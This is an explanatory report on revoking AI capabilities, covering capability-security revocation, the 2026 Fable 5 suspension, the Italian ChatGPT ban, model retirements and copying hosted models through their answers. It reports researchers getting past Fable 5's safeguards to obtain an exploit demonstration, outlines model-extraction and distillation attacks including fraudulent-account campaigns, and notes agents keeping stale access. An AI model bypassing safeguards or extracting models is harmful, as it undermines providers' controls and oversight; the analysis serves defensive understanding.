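# Can an AI capability be revoked by withdrawing a component after the fact?

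## What it means to take a capability away

A company sorts customer complaints with a language model that runs on a provider's machines. If the provider closes the company's account, the company can no longer send the model new complaints, but it still has a year of the model's answers.

Revoking an AI capability means taking away something that a person, an organisation or another AI system has been able to do with the help of AI. Ordinarily the only way to do this is to withdraw a component the ability depends on. This can mean closing an account, recalling a file, deleting a document, or retraining a model so that it stops answering some class of question. Providers do this when they retire old models, regulators when a company has built a model on data it had no right to use, and developers when a model turns out to contain dangerous knowledge. The ability may remain, fully or partly,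 after the component is gone, because the user had time to work with the component before losing it.

### Access, component and ability

People who talk about "revoking" a model often conflate the component, access to it, and the capability. The component is the part itself, such as a model or a collection of documents. Access is the means by which a holder (the person, organisation or AI system whose capability someone wants to remove) uses the component. The capability is what the holder itself can do, which only a test of the holder can establish.

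In the complaints case, the component still runs and other customers still use it, but the company has lost access. Whether the company can still sort complaints depends on what it does with the saved answers, how much its staff learned from them, and who else sells such a service. In other cases, a provider may put a weaker model behind the same name, so that customers keep their access but lose some of the ability. Or a publisher may delete every copy of a model it holds, which changes nothing for people who have already downloaded it. "Withdrawal" therefore means only the act of cutting off a component, whether or not the capability is lost too.

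People withdraw different components in different ways:

| Component | What it is | What withdrawal looks like |
|---|---|---|
| Hosted model | A model on its provider's machines; users reach it through an app or an API (a programming interface) and never hold its weights | The provider retires the model or closes an account |
| Weights | The learned numbers that make up a trained model; whoever has them can run and change it | The publisher takes the files down, or a regulator orders holders to delete them |
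| Retrieval store | A searchable collection of documents that a model reads from when it answers | The operator deletes documents or cuts the connection |
| Tool | A program or service that handles part of a task for a person or a model, such as a search engine or a coding assistant | The supplier or an employer switches it off |
| Knowledge inside the weights | What a model can recall or do without looking anything up | The developer changes the model so that it no longer has the knowledge, which researchers call unlearning |

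Knowledge in a model's weights differs from the other entries because it has no file or address of its own, and the same weights also store a lot of other information.

### How a capability survives

The simplest way to keep a capability is to keep a copy of the component. If the company had run the model from weights on its own disks, an account closure would not have affected it.

Stored outputs are weaker than a copy, but often more useful than they sound. A year of saved answers works as a lookup table that covers past complaints and new ones similar enough to match. If customers mostly complain about the same forty things, the table will answer most complaints, but it won't cover complaints about a new product.

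The company can get around that limit by training its own model on the saved pairs of complaint and answer. This is called distillation, and the resulting student model can handle new complaints with varying success. The company can train the student even after the account has closed, because the training needs only the saved pairs.

A learned substitute is harder to see from outside. Clerks who have read the model's answers every day for a year may have learned to apply its categories unaided, or one of them may have written them down as a page of rules. An AI system can do something similar if it keeps notes on what a tool returned.

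Finally, the company can go to another supplier. The complaints still get sorted, even though nothing of the old component remains and the original provider may have withdrawn it without error.

These routes differ in how much preparation they require. A copy, a stock of answers or a trained clerk must be in place before access is withdrawn, so notice matters. A holder who hears in March that access ends in June has three months to prepare. A holder can buy a replacement after the withdrawal without any preparation, provided one is for sale.

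### Measuring what went

To say how much a withdrawal removed, one needs a scale. The one below is this report's own and comes from no source. It uses scores on a test of the task in question, all taken with the same budget of money, computing and time:

- P1 is the best score the holder can reach with the component.
- P2 is the best score the holder can reach after withdrawal.
- P0 is the never-had baseline, the score the holder would reach if it had never had the component.

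Share removed = (P1 − P2) / (P1 − P0)

In a hypothetical case, a company sorts 80 of every 100 complaints correctly with a model, and would sort 30 correctly if it had never had the model. After the model is withdrawn, the company works from its saved answers and sorts 70 correctly. The model had added 50 points and the company has lost 10 of them, so the withdrawal removed 10/50, or 20%, of what the model added. Dividing the loss by the full score of 80 would give only an eighth, because that score includes 30 points the model never supplied.

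Revocation is complete at 100%, when the holder is back at the baseline. The figure can exceed 100% if the clerks let their own skills lapse while they relied on the model and now do worse than people who never used it. It can fall below zero if the replacement is better than the original. The figure is useless when P1 and P0 are close together. If the component added only two points, an error of one point in P2 moves the result by 50 percentage points.

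P0 can't be measured directly, because nobody can observe the same company in a history where it never had the model. The practical substitute is either a similar holder that never had the component or the holder's own record from before it did. The substitute also needs a date, because P0 can change. If a rival service comes on the market that would bring anybody to 70, a company that never had the original model would now score 70 too, so P0 rises from 30 to 70 and the share removed becomes 10/10, or 100%. This correctly shows that the former customer keeps no advantage from having had the model. For somebody who wanted the complaints to go unsorted, the relevant measure is P2 itself.

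The budget has to stay fixed because almost any holder can recover a lost score by spending more. If the company hires thirty clerks and its score returns to 80, a comparison without a fixed budget would put the share removed at zero, even though the company now pays many times as much for the same result.

The share removed also doesn't show how hard the capability is to regain, so it needs a second measure beside it. Recovery cost is the data, computing, money or time that the holder must spend to regain the capability after withdrawal. Suppose two companies each lose 80% of a capability on the day their accounts close. One trains a student model over a weekend on the answers it saved. The other saved nothing and must pay experts for a year to label complaints by hand. Their scores on the first day are identical, but the second company's recovery cost is much higher. Recovery cost can be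 compared with what a newcomer would need to reach the same level. If the former holder needs only a tenth as much, it kept something that the first day's score didn't measure.

### An older lesson from computer security

Computer scientists were debating revocation decades before companies sold access to language models, and they used the word "capability" in a different sense. Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* defines a capability as "an unforgeable ticket" that proves its bearer's right to use the object named on it. Its glossary defines "revoke" as taking away previously authorised access. A capability in this older sense is a transferable right of access, so it belongs with access in the three-way division above. This report uses "ticket" for the older sense to keep the two distinct.

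Programs can copy tickets and pass them on, which makes tickets convenient but hard to revoke. Redell's doctoral thesis, *Naming and Protection in Extendible Operating Systems* (1974), illustrates the problem with two programs, A and B, and an object X. A gives B a copy of its ticket for X. Later, A trusts B less and sends it a weaker ticket, but B still has the old one and may have passed copies to other programs. Redell concluded that with plain copying, "privileges once granted can never be revoked".

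Each of the obvious remedies has a drawback. A could search B's memory and delete every copy of the ticket, but B may move copies during the search, and programs outside A's control may already hold some. The system could mark the ticket as uncopyable, but then B could not even pass it to a subroutine, which would make it nearly useless. The owner of X could give X a new identifier, so that every outstanding ticket no longer refers to anything. This works, but it cuts off every ticket holder at once.

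The better way is to put an intermediary between the holder and the resource. Redell's thesis called this intermediary a "caretaker" and described it as a standard escape hatch in protection systems, so the idea predates the thesis, though later writers have attached Redell's name to it. *Capability Myths Demolished* (Miller, Yee and Shapiro, 2003) gives the clearest account. Alice, Bob and Carol are programs. Alice has a ticket for Carol and needs to give Bob temporary use of Carol.

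1. Alice creates two small linked programs, a forwarder F and a revoker R. R holds a ticket for Carol.
2. Alice gives Bob a ticket for F and keeps R. Bob never receives a ticket for Carol.
3. Bob sends F whatever messages Bob would have sent to Carol. They pass through R to Carol, so that F serves Bob as if it were Carol.
4. When Alice wants to end the arrangement, Alice instructs R to stop, and R drops its ticket for Carol.
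5. Bob still has the ticket for F, but messages to F now go nowhere.

If Bob has shared F with a fourth program, Ted, then Ted loses access to Carol at the same moment Bob does, because F was all that Bob had to share. Going through F adds a hop to every message. Redell worried about this overhead, but Miller and colleagues report that two later operating systems, KeyKOS and EROS, reduced it by caching the route.

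Miller and colleagues were responding to a series of security researchers who had written that ticket-based systems cannot revoke access at all. They agree that once Bob holds a ticket, nobody else can remove it, and he still holds it after step 5. But Alice has revoked the access to Carol that the ticket used to give. They trace the researchers' mistake to a comparison with door keys. If a ticket were a metal key that anyone could copy, and Carol were a door, there would be no place to put a forwarder. In the systems they defend, a ticket can lead to a program, so there is always a place for one.

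Miller and Shapiro's *Paradigm Regained* distinguishes permission from authority. Permission is what a program may do to the objects it can reach directly. Authority is the effect it can have on objects by any allowed route, including through other programs. Bob never had permission to use Carol, only authority over Carol through F, and Bob lost that authority. Someone who checked only the list of permissions would therefore see no change between step 3 and step 5.

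In a mailing-list thread, Bill Frantz (2015) quoted Jerry Leichter, who admired *Capability Myths Demolished* but thought it "cheats a bit" by answering claims that tickets cannot do something with a neat extension of the model that can. The complaint seems weak to me in this case, because the forwarder is an ordinary program that needs no new machinery.

 Miller and Shapiro build it using only features of a design that Dennis and van Horn published in 1966.

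The complaint does reflect a real limit, though, because the forwarder helps only if Alice put it in place before Bob got any access. Redell conceded that such schemes require deciding early which tickets one may later want to revoke, and advised making a ticket revocable whenever there was any doubt about the program receiving it. Miller and Shapiro accept the same limit, noting that Alice can give Bob an additional, revocable right but cannot take away rights Bob already held. They add in a footnote that the simple caretaker also assumes Carol will not give clients a direct ticket to Carol. If Carol does, Bob can bypass F permanently.

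Some AI components can be revoked after they are handed out, and others can't. A hosted model has a forwarder from the start, because every question passes through the provider's machines and the provider can disable the customer's account key. Downloaded weights correspond to Redell's plain copy, which has no forwarder to shut off. A retrieval store or a tool can be either, depending on whether the holder queries it over a network or keeps it on a disk.

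Even a perfect forwarder can block only future messages. Redell noted that revocation cannot undo what a program did with a ticket while it was valid. Revocation is even more limited for information. In Miller and Shapiro's model, plain data is "knowledge limited rather than permission limited", so a program that already knows a number needs no ticket to use it. Suppose Carol is a file of 1,000 records, and Bob copied 900 of them before Alice used the revoker. On a test of looking up all 1,000 records, Bob would have scored 100 before the revocation and would score 90 after it, against a baseline of zero. The revocation worked exactly as designed but removed only 10% of the capability. Bob also loses access to every later correction to the file, which this test doesn't measure.

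Designers of AI agents, systems that carry out tasks by calling tools, have recently adopted the same mechanisms. *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations* (2026) lists the methods it takes from earlier revocation research: indirection (the forwarder's principle), version numbers, expiry dates and online checks of a ticket's validity. *DelegateGuard* (2026) addresses Ted's position. When an agent passes part of its access to a helper, revoking the agent's ticket also cancels every ticket descended from it, so a helper that resumes after the main task is cancelled can do nothing.

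*Lingering Authority* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) tested how much revocation adds for coding agents, which edit and run software. These agents can keep access longer than they need it. For example, an agent that needs to change one file for one step can still write to it an hour later. Santos-Grueiro's monitor, PORTICO, issues a temporary handle for the file and cancels it when the step is over, for instance once the tests pass. The comparison system granted the same access at the same moments but never cancelled it. Both systems did equally well on the tasks in this part of the study. Afterwards, PORTICO blocked all ten attempts to reuse an old handle, while the comparison system allowed all ten. The trials were small and controlled, and the result depends on every tool call going through the monitor.

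Santos-Grueiro writes of past use, "Revocation leaves prior context intact." In the paper's example, a file's name may stay in the agent's conversation after the handle is gone. The file's contents may stay there too if the agent has read them. The agent can then keep reasoning from that text and can write it out again wherever it still has write permission.

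## Switching off a hosted model

Every request to a hosted model passes through the provider's machines, so the provider can restrict access in several ways. It can close a single account, though the owner may return through a reseller. It can refuse requests from one country. It can withdraw one version of a model and leave the others running, or shut down the whole service. It can also limit what a model does by screening requests and sending some of them to a weaker model. Many customers reach a model through another company, such as a cloud service or GitHub, the code-hosting site whose Copilot assistant offers models from several developers. These intermediaries can choose to stop offering a model, and they lose access to it when the provider switches it off.

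When a provider switches off a hosted model, new requests fail immediately. An agent halfway through a job stops, and a product that forwards its users' questions to the model can't answer them unless its builders prepared a fallback. Customers who paid to have the model fine-tuned also lose the tuned version, because its weights were on the provider's machines, though they still have the examples they tuned it on.

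Whatever customers stored for themselves stays with them, and some of it is more useful than the rest:

| What the customer keeps | What it can still do | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Saved outputs | Answer old questions again; serve as training data for another model | New questions |
| Code already written | Run as before, if it doesn't call the model | Repairs and extensions, which now need another author |
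| Prompts | Instruct a replacement model | Wording tuned to the old model's quirks may suit the new one badly |
| Test sets | Show which replacement does the job well enough | They can't do the job themselves |
| Cached answers | Serve repeated requests automatically | Anything not asked before, and anything past the cache's expiry date |

A cache is a store of past answers that a program checks before it calls the model. The simplest kind returns an old answer only when a new request has exactly the same text as a past one. Others accept a request that is close in meaning, which covers more cases but sometimes returns the answer to a slightly different question. Suppose a help desk gets 1,000 questions a day and 600 of them repeat earlier ones word for word. On the day after the model is shut down, the cache still answers 600 questions. That number falls as the company changes its products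 and customers ask about new things.

A test set is no help on the first day, but it may save the most money later. With 500 worked examples, a customer can try three rival models in an afternoon and pick one, instead of learning from complaints how well a replacement works.

### The order of 12 June 2026

The largest sudden withdrawal of a hosted model so far involved Claude Fable 5, made by the American company Anthropic. Anthropic released it on 9 June 2026 together with Claude Mythos 5, which shares the same underlying model but had fewer safeguards. Anthropic gave Mythos 5 only to a small group of trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity work. The public got Fable 5, which used classifiers, smaller AI systems that watch the exchange and block certain kinds of request. *The Law of Stop* (2026) describes how these classifiers diverted requests touching on cybersecurity, biology and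 chemistry to a weaker model.

Three days later, at 5:21 p.m. Washington time on Friday, the company received an export-control directive. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, the directive required it to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. Americans could in principle have kept using the models, but Anthropic disabled both for every customer the same day.

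Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company suspended access for everyone because the order took effect immediately and it had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time. Providers can block a country with fair success because a request carries a network address that usually shows where it came from, but the address doesn't show the user's nationality. A French engineer in Ohio and an American at the next desk send requests that look identical, perhaps through the same company account. Many requests also come from products built on the model, whose users the provider has never met. The consultancy Forrester argued in *Total Recall* that Anthropic would not have needed to suspend everyone if it could already have shut out non-citizens and shown that its customers could do the same. Forrester added that doing this is far harder than saying it is possible.

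The provider couldn't tell the groups of holders apart, so a restriction on one group became a withdrawal from all of them. Redell had described the same problem with giving an object a new identifier, which cuts off every ticket holder at once. Providers of hosted models normally avoid this by giving each account its own key, but the keys identified accounts rather than the people the order concerned.

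Stan (2026), in *US orders Anthropic to shut down Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, reported that Washington appeared to have forced a commercial AI product offline for the first time. Legal commentators cited in *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) called the order the first enforcement of export controls against access to a running model, rather than against chip shipments or weight transfers. The government did not publish the directive or state its legal basis, so what the public knows of its wording comes largely from Anthropic.

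The government issued the order because it had learned of a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. When Anthropic tested other models on the same material, weaker ones, including its own Claude Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried could produce the exploit demonstration. Opus 4.8 stayed online throughout. If those tests are right, someone could find these particular flaws as well on 13 June as on 11 June, so the withdrawal removed none of the ability that had prompted it. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that conclusion, however, and its tests covered only the behaviour in the Amazon report, not what else people might have got out of Fable 5 with more effort.

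The cutoff was quick and extended to intermediaries. GitHub (2026) announced on 12 June that it had suspended Fable 5 across all of Copilot that day, with every other Claude model still available.

### How access came back

The government let the models return in stages. On 26 June it approved Mythos 5 for a set of American organisations, which Info-Tech Research Group's *Big 5 AI Vendor Roundup* (2026) put at roughly 100. On 30 June it lifted the controls on both models. The next day, Bove (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that Fable 5 was available again worldwide.

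Stanciuc (2026) reported in *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick dropped the licence requirement. In exchange, Anthropic promised to find and deal with security problems on its own initiative, tell the authorities about malicious use, and help write standards for later models. Anthropic specified that it would give government testers early access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, share information about serious jailbreaks (ways of getting past a model's safeguards), and set aside staff and computing power for joint research. Sobhan (2026) noted in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that Washington had also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners.

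Zheng (2026), in *Claude Fable 5 access restored on AI Gateway*, told customers of the hosting company Vercel that only the safety classifiers had changed when the model returned, and advised them to set up a fallback model because routine coding and debugging might now trigger a block. Anthropic had trained a new classifier that stopped the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also flagged more harmless requests. Blocked requests went to Opus 4.8, so a programmer whose debugging request triggered the classifier on 2 July had access to Fable 5 but only got the ability of Opus 4.8 for that request.

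Anthropic also limited subscribers on most paid plans to using half of their weekly allowance on Fable 5 until 7 July, after which it planned to charge for the model separately. It then moved the date more than once. Willison (2026) quoted an extension to 19 July and linked it to the arrival of a comparable model from OpenAI.

### What Fable 5's users did without it

There is little direct evidence of what customers lost. Forrester thought substantial harm to large companies was unlikely, because few had built anything important on a model that had existed for three days. It based this judgement on general knowledge of such companies and gave no count of affected products. It warned that a later suspension might come after customers had had time to build on a model.

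Hua (2026) provides the best measurement in *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done*, treating the 19 days as a natural experiment. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can add a line to a programmer's work naming the model that helped. Hua collected public GitHub pull requests with this line. A pull request is a proposed change to a project's code, and merging it means accepting it into the project. Hua followed 297 developers who had named Fable 5 in at least one pull request during its first three days, and compared them with 8,908 who used Opus 4.8 in the same period and never named Fable 5.

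The users switched almost at once. While Fable 5 was available, 82.3% of the first group's pull requests named it. During the suspension that fell to 0.9%, and 74.6% named Opus 4.8. Opus 4.8 scores 10.8 percentage points lower than Fable 5 on SWE-Bench Pro, a test of programming problems from real projects. Many of the users didn't go back when Fable 5 returned. From 2 to 15 July, only 26.9% of their pull requests named it.

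Hua then tested whether the loss showed in finished work, measured by the share of pull requests merged within seven days. The difference-in-differences method subtracts the comparison group's change from the Fable 5 group's change over the same dates, which removes the effect of a holiday or an outage that slowed everybody down. With Fable 5 available, the group's merge rate was 1.4 percentage points higher than during the suspension (95% confidence interval −1.4 to +4.3), so the data are compatible with no effect, a small gain or a slight loss. The developers did not slow down either, opening 4.8 pull requests a day each before the release, 5.0 during the suspension and 5.2 after it.

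On this measure, Fable 5 had added too little over Opus 4.8 for anyone to detect the effect of removing it, so any figure for the share removed would be noise. These numbers therefore don't show that the developers kept Fable 5's ability.

The merge rate also had little room to rise with a better model, because developers were already getting 92.7% of their pull requests merged within a week before the release. In the 2,019 pull requests that Hua examined closely, developers had merged 95% themselves, and 90% had no approval from any other account. The typical wait was under half an hour. A merge that fast, by the person who wrote the code, mostly records that they have stopped working on it. Finishing a harder task or avoiding a bug would not change the merge rate. One of the alternative analyses, which included all pull requests and counted every developer equally, gave a statistically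 significant gain of 3.6 points. That deserves some attention, though one positive result among many checks is weak evidence.

The low rate of return after 1 July could have several causes. Some developers may have found Opus 4.8 good enough, and others may have run into the new classifier or the cap on weekly use. According to the newsletter Claude Marketplaces, Fable 5 also cost twice as much as Opus 4.8 for those paying by the token, the small unit of text by which providers bill. Hua's data can't separate these causes, but they do show that this group already had a replacement from the same provider in the same program, and that switching took less than a day.

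Some customers may have left Anthropic altogether. News reports relied on figures from OpenRouter, a service that lets developers switch between several hundred models. KrASIA's *Chinese AI usage by US firms soared after Mythos restrictions* reported that use of Chinese models on OpenRouter reached 25 trillion tokens in the last week of June, more than double the figure at the end of May. An unsigned study, *Quantitative Analysis* (2026), put Anthropic's share of OpenRouter traffic at 20.7% in the week of Fable 5's launch and 17.6% in the last week of June, while GLM, a family of models from the Chinese company Z.ai, rose from zero to 6.7%.

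I put little weight on these figures as a measure of what the suspension did. The study's daily table shows an older GLM model handling about 63 billion tokens a day in early June, which is between 1% and 2% of all traffic, so the rise didn't start from zero. Anthropic's share was 19.1% in the week before the launch, so about half of the reported fall was a return to that level. The main difficulty is that Z.ai released GLM-5.2, a cheap and capable new model, within days of the order. Quartz (2026) reported that American companies had been sending more than 30% of their OpenRouter tokens to Chinese models every week since 8 February, four months before the suspension. Coinbase, the cryptocurrency exchange that KrASIA used as an example, gave cost as its reason.

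### What they had saved

People kept the work they had already done with Fable 5. For example, a company that had used it before 12 June to rewrite an old program in a newer programming language would have kept the new version, and would have missed the model only when it had another program to rewrite.

Some users had also saved logs of the model's work. Glint Research's *Fable 5 traces* (2026), published on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and datasets, holds 4,665 examples from 60 coding sessions. Each example pairs the preceding conversation with a reasoning trace (the text a model writes while working towards an answer) and the model's next step, which in 81% of cases was a tool call, such as a command or a file edit. The group listed distillation among the intended uses. *Claude Code traces preview*, another page offering Fable 5 logs, describes them as what its makers could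 collect "before it was taken away" and says they had no idea whether the model would return.

Switching off a model does not recall collections of its output. In a note in *Glint Research*, CompactAI asked someone who had reposted the Glint Research files to delete them or add a credit line, and mentioned that other copies were in circulation. By late June, the Hugging Face user owj0421 had compiled a list, *fable5*, of several separate sets of Fable 5 output.

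The logs are a narrow substitute for the model, though. About four-fifths of the Glint Research examples come from folders under a single user's home directory, and 2,024 of the 4,665 come from one project in it. Someone writing a different program would find almost nothing useful to look up. The logs would have wider value only if another model were trained on them.

### Italy without ChatGPT

Fable 5's users had a close substitute from the same company. In contrast, Italy's data protection authority blocked all of ChatGPT from 1 April 2023 over privacy concerns, though the service kept running in other countries. Kreitmeir and Raschky, two economists at Monash University, examined what followed in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023).

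They compared GitHub users in Italy with users in Austria and France, more than 8,000 in all, between 27 March and 11 April. Like Hua, they used difference-in-differences. Their preferred outcome was whether a user published a release (a finished version of a program that others can install) on a given day. In the first two working days after the ban, the chance of a release among Italian developers who listed an employer or other organisation fell by 1.2 percentage points, about half the average of 2.4%. Over the next three working days in the data, 5, 6 and 11 April, the difference shrank to 0.3 points and was no longer statistically significant, although the ban was still in force.

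The paper's abstract describes this drop in releases as a 50% fall in developers' "output", which overstates the result. Releases are rare, so halving them means about 12 fewer per 1,000 developers per day. Total activity on GitHub didn't fall, and neither of two broader measures of coding work changed significantly. Developers who listed no organisation showed no effect on any measure. The drop in releases may well be real, but a few postponed launches could produce it.

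Kreitmeir and Raschky proposed that the recovery happened because Italians had regained access to ChatGPT. They measured daily Google searches for virtual private networks, which route a connection through another country, and the number of people using Tor, a program that hides a user's location. They compared Italy with a synthetic control, a weighted mix of other EU countries chosen to match Italy's figures before the ban. Use of these bypass tools rose significantly. On this account, developers lost two days setting up a way around the block, then resumed using the component that had officially been withdrawn. A country block filters requests by where they appear to come from, so a user who appears to be in Austria gets through.

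That explanation fits the timing, but the study never observed the same person losing ChatGPT, installing a bypass and publishing again. *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), a later version of the work, notes that developers in Italy could still use GitHub Copilot, which is built for writing code, throughout the ban. It cautions that its estimates cover only the effect of losing ChatGPT.

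The later results also differ from the first ones. *AI and jobs* (2025), a review of research on AI and employment, reports from the 2024 version that less experienced developers produced more and better work without ChatGPT. *Beyond Code* (2025), which describes what appears to be the same study, adds that the ban had no significant overall effect on the quantity or quality of Italian output. In the 2023 paper, the fall in releases was clearest among developers with 15 or fewer GitHub followers, a group the paper suggests may be less skilled. The two versions thus suggest opposite effects on beginners, and neither is a firm basis for saying who is harmed when a hosted model is withdrawn. In both, any overall loss was too small or too brief to show up for long.

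In both natural experiments, people had used a new tool for only a few months or a few days when they lost access to it, and something similar was available. These experiments can't show what would happen to a company that had rebuilt its work around one model over several years and then lost every model of that class.

### Retirement

In most withdrawals, a provider retires an old version to free computing power for a new one, and it usually gives notice. On 31 July 2026 GitHub (2026) announced that it would drop six models from Copilot on 1 September, and named at least one replacement for each. Customers had a month to run their prompts and test sets on the suggested replacements. Individual subscribers on annual plans could keep one of the six, Claude Sonnet 4.6, after 1 September.

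In an early case, OpenAI told users of Codex, its model for writing code, on a Monday in March 2023 that it would end support that Thursday. Researchers had published many studies based on Codex, and they objected that nobody would be able to repeat the experiments. OpenAI then kept the model open to researchers who applied through a special access programme. A newer and better code model would not have helped them, because checking a finding about Codex requires Codex itself. Saved outputs let researchers re-examine old answers but not test new questions. By switching off the hosted model, OpenAI alone could have made it impossible to repeat these experiments.

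When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from the ChatGPT menu without warning. Many users had grown attached to the older model's way of talking, and after they protested, OpenAI restored it for paying subscribers within days. OpenAI retired the model from ChatGPT for good on 13 February 2026, with two weeks' notice, and said that 0.1% of users still chose it on a given day. At the time of that announcement, developers could still use GPT-4o through the API. As with Codex, a stronger replacement did not satisfy the people who objected. They could keep their old conversations, but they wanted new replies in the same style.

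How much capability a user loses when a provider retires a hosted model depends on what they used it for. A company that uses the model to sort complaints can switch to any other model that sorts them equally well. A researcher repeating an experiment needs the same weights, which no other supplier offers.

A provider gives up very little by switching off a hosted model, because it can keep the weights. OpenAI could restore GPT-4o within days because it still had them. In November 2025, Anthropic committed to preserving the weights of every model it has publicly released for at least as long as the company exists. Retiring a model on those terms ends customers' access, but the company can run it again whenever it has spare hardware. After Fable 5 went offline in June 2026, Anthropic kept the weights through the 19 days when no customer could use the model, and it was publicly available again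 one day after the government lifted its order.

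## Copying a hosted model through its answers

A model trained on a hosted model's answers keeps working after the provider closes the account used to collect them. Researchers call any attempt to rebuild a model from its answers "model extraction". For language models the usual method is distillation, in which a "student" model is trained on the answers of a "teacher", here the hosted model. AI companies routinely distil their own large models into smaller ones that cost less to run. Withdrawal becomes difficult when another company owns the student, because the teacher's owner can switch off the teacher but has no control over the student.

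### Training a student

Suppose the company that sorts complaints with a hosted model wants a student of its own.

1. The company chooses questions, in this case 20,000 real complaints. The choice limits what the student can learn. If every complaint is about a late delivery, the student gets no practice with refunds.
2. It collects answers by sending each complaint to the hosted model and storing the reply. It may throw out replies that fail a check. Code is easy to check, because a program can run it against tests.
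3. It trains the student. It usually starts from a model that can already handle language, often one with published weights, and adjusts those weights until the student gives the stored answers a high probability.

A language model writes one token at a time, and before each token it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. Training works by lowering a number called the loss, which measures how far the student is from the teacher. If the company has only the text of the answers, the loss for one answer is

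Loss on text = − Σₜ log q(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

Here x is the complaint, yₜ is the t-th token of the stored answer, and q is the probability that the student gives to that token after the complaint and the earlier tokens. If the provider also reveals the teacher's probabilities p, the company can compare the two models on every token v in the vocabulary:

Loss on probabilities = Σₜ Σᵥ p(v | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁) log [ p(v | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁) / q(v | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁) ]

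Suppose that, when naming a category, the teacher gives 70% to "billing", 20% to "delivery" and 10% to "other", while the student gives 50%, 30% and 20%. The teacher writes "billing". The loss on text is −ln 0.5, or 0.69. Training on this one answer can bring that loss to zero only by pushing the student to 100% for "billing", well above the teacher's 70%. The loss on probabilities is 0.7 ln(0.7/0.5) + 0.2 ln(0.2/0.3) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.2), or about 0.09, and it reaches zero when the student gives exactly 70%, 20% and 10%. Over many similar complaints, both losses move the student toward the same probabilities, because the teacher writes "billing" about seven times in ten. Seeing the probabilities only reduces the number of answers the company has to collect.

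"Distillation" originally meant training a model to match a teacher model's probabilities. Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, points out in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* that outsiders can't do this with commercial models, because the APIs don't expose those probabilities. The term now mostly refers to training on the teacher's text output.

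### From exact copies to imitations

Some older commercial models returned enough information in their answers for a customer to copy them exactly. Florian Tramèr and colleagues demonstrated this in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (2016) on targets including logistic regression, a simple model that multiplies each input feature by a weight, adds a constant b, and turns the total into a probability p. Anyone who sees p can recover the total, which equals ln(p/(1 − p)), so each answer gives one linear equation in the weights and b. A model with d features has d weights and one constant, so d + 1 well-chosen questions are enough to solve for all of them.

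Take a hypothetical spam filter with two features, the number of links in a message and the number of earlier messages from the same sender. A customer asks three questions:

| Links | Earlier messages | Filter's answer, p | ln(p/(1 − p)) | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.6225 | 0.5 | b = 0.5 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.9241 | 2.5 | First weight = 2.5 − 0.5 = 2 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.3775 | −0.5 | Second weight = −0.5 − 0.5 = −1 |

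The customer now has the whole filter. For a message with three links and four earlier messages, the copy computes 2 × 3 − 1 × 4 + 0.5 = 2.5, which converts to a probability of 0.9241, and the original gives the same result. If the provider closes the account after the third answer, it removes none of the capability, and the customer misses only later improvements to the filter.

Giving less detail in the answers makes the copy worse, though not by much in this case. If the filter rounds its answers to whole percentages, the customer gets weights of 1.95 and −0.98 and a constant of 0.49, and the copy still gives 92% for the new message. If the filter returns only "spam" or "not spam", each answer shows only which side of a line the message falls on, so the customer needs to ask many more questions to locate the line. Tramèr and colleagues found that models could still be copied when the probabilities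 were hidden in this way.

A large language model has billions of weights and many layers, so nobody can recover it by solving a few linear equations. Nicholas Carlini and colleagues came closest in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), but recovered only the final layer. That layer multiplies an internal list of numbers by a matrix to produce a score for each token in the vocabulary. If the internal list has 1,024 entries, at most 1,024 of the full score lists can be linearly independent, no matter how many are collected. Counting the independent lists therefore gives the length of the internal list, which is the model's width. Similar algebra gives the matrix, up to an unknown change of coordinates. The researchers did this to two small OpenAI models for under $20, and OpenAI and Google then changed their APIs to make the attack harder. The final layer can't answer questions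 without the layers below it, so copying this part of the component did not reproduce the capability.

It is possible to copy a model's behaviour without its weights, but early attempts copied less than they seemed to. Arnav Gudibande and colleagues, in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), trained open models on up to 150 million tokens of ChatGPT's output. Human raters judged about 70% of the trained models' answers as good as ChatGPT's or better. The models had picked up ChatGPT's confident, well-organised style, but on tests of knowledge and problem solving they had closed little or none of the gap with ChatGPT, except on tasks that the training data covered heavily. When the researchers trained a model only on factual questions like those in one of the tests, its accuracy on that test rose sharply.

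Distillers can therefore expect to copy a narrow skill more easily than general ability if they ask the teacher about that skill many times. Since 2023, the models that students start from have become much better, and teachers now carry out long tasks, so a record of one job contains dozens of commands and edits to learn from.

### The campaigns of 2026

The amount of data has also grown. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (23 February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of collecting Claude's answers to train their own models. It counted more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, and attributed over 13 million to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models, and 150,000 to DeepSeek. Assuming 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange, Lambert estimated that the two larger campaigns collected a total of 150 to 400 billion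 tokens, at least a thousand times as many as Gudibande and colleagues used.

The companies mostly wanted to copy Claude's skills in coding, tool use and reasoning. DeepSeek's prompts also asked Claude to write out step-by-step reasoning that might have led to a finished answer. Other prompts had Claude grade answers against a scoring guide. Such grades are useful in reinforcement learning, where the student model learns from its own attempts at a task because training favours the ones that the teacher model scores highly.

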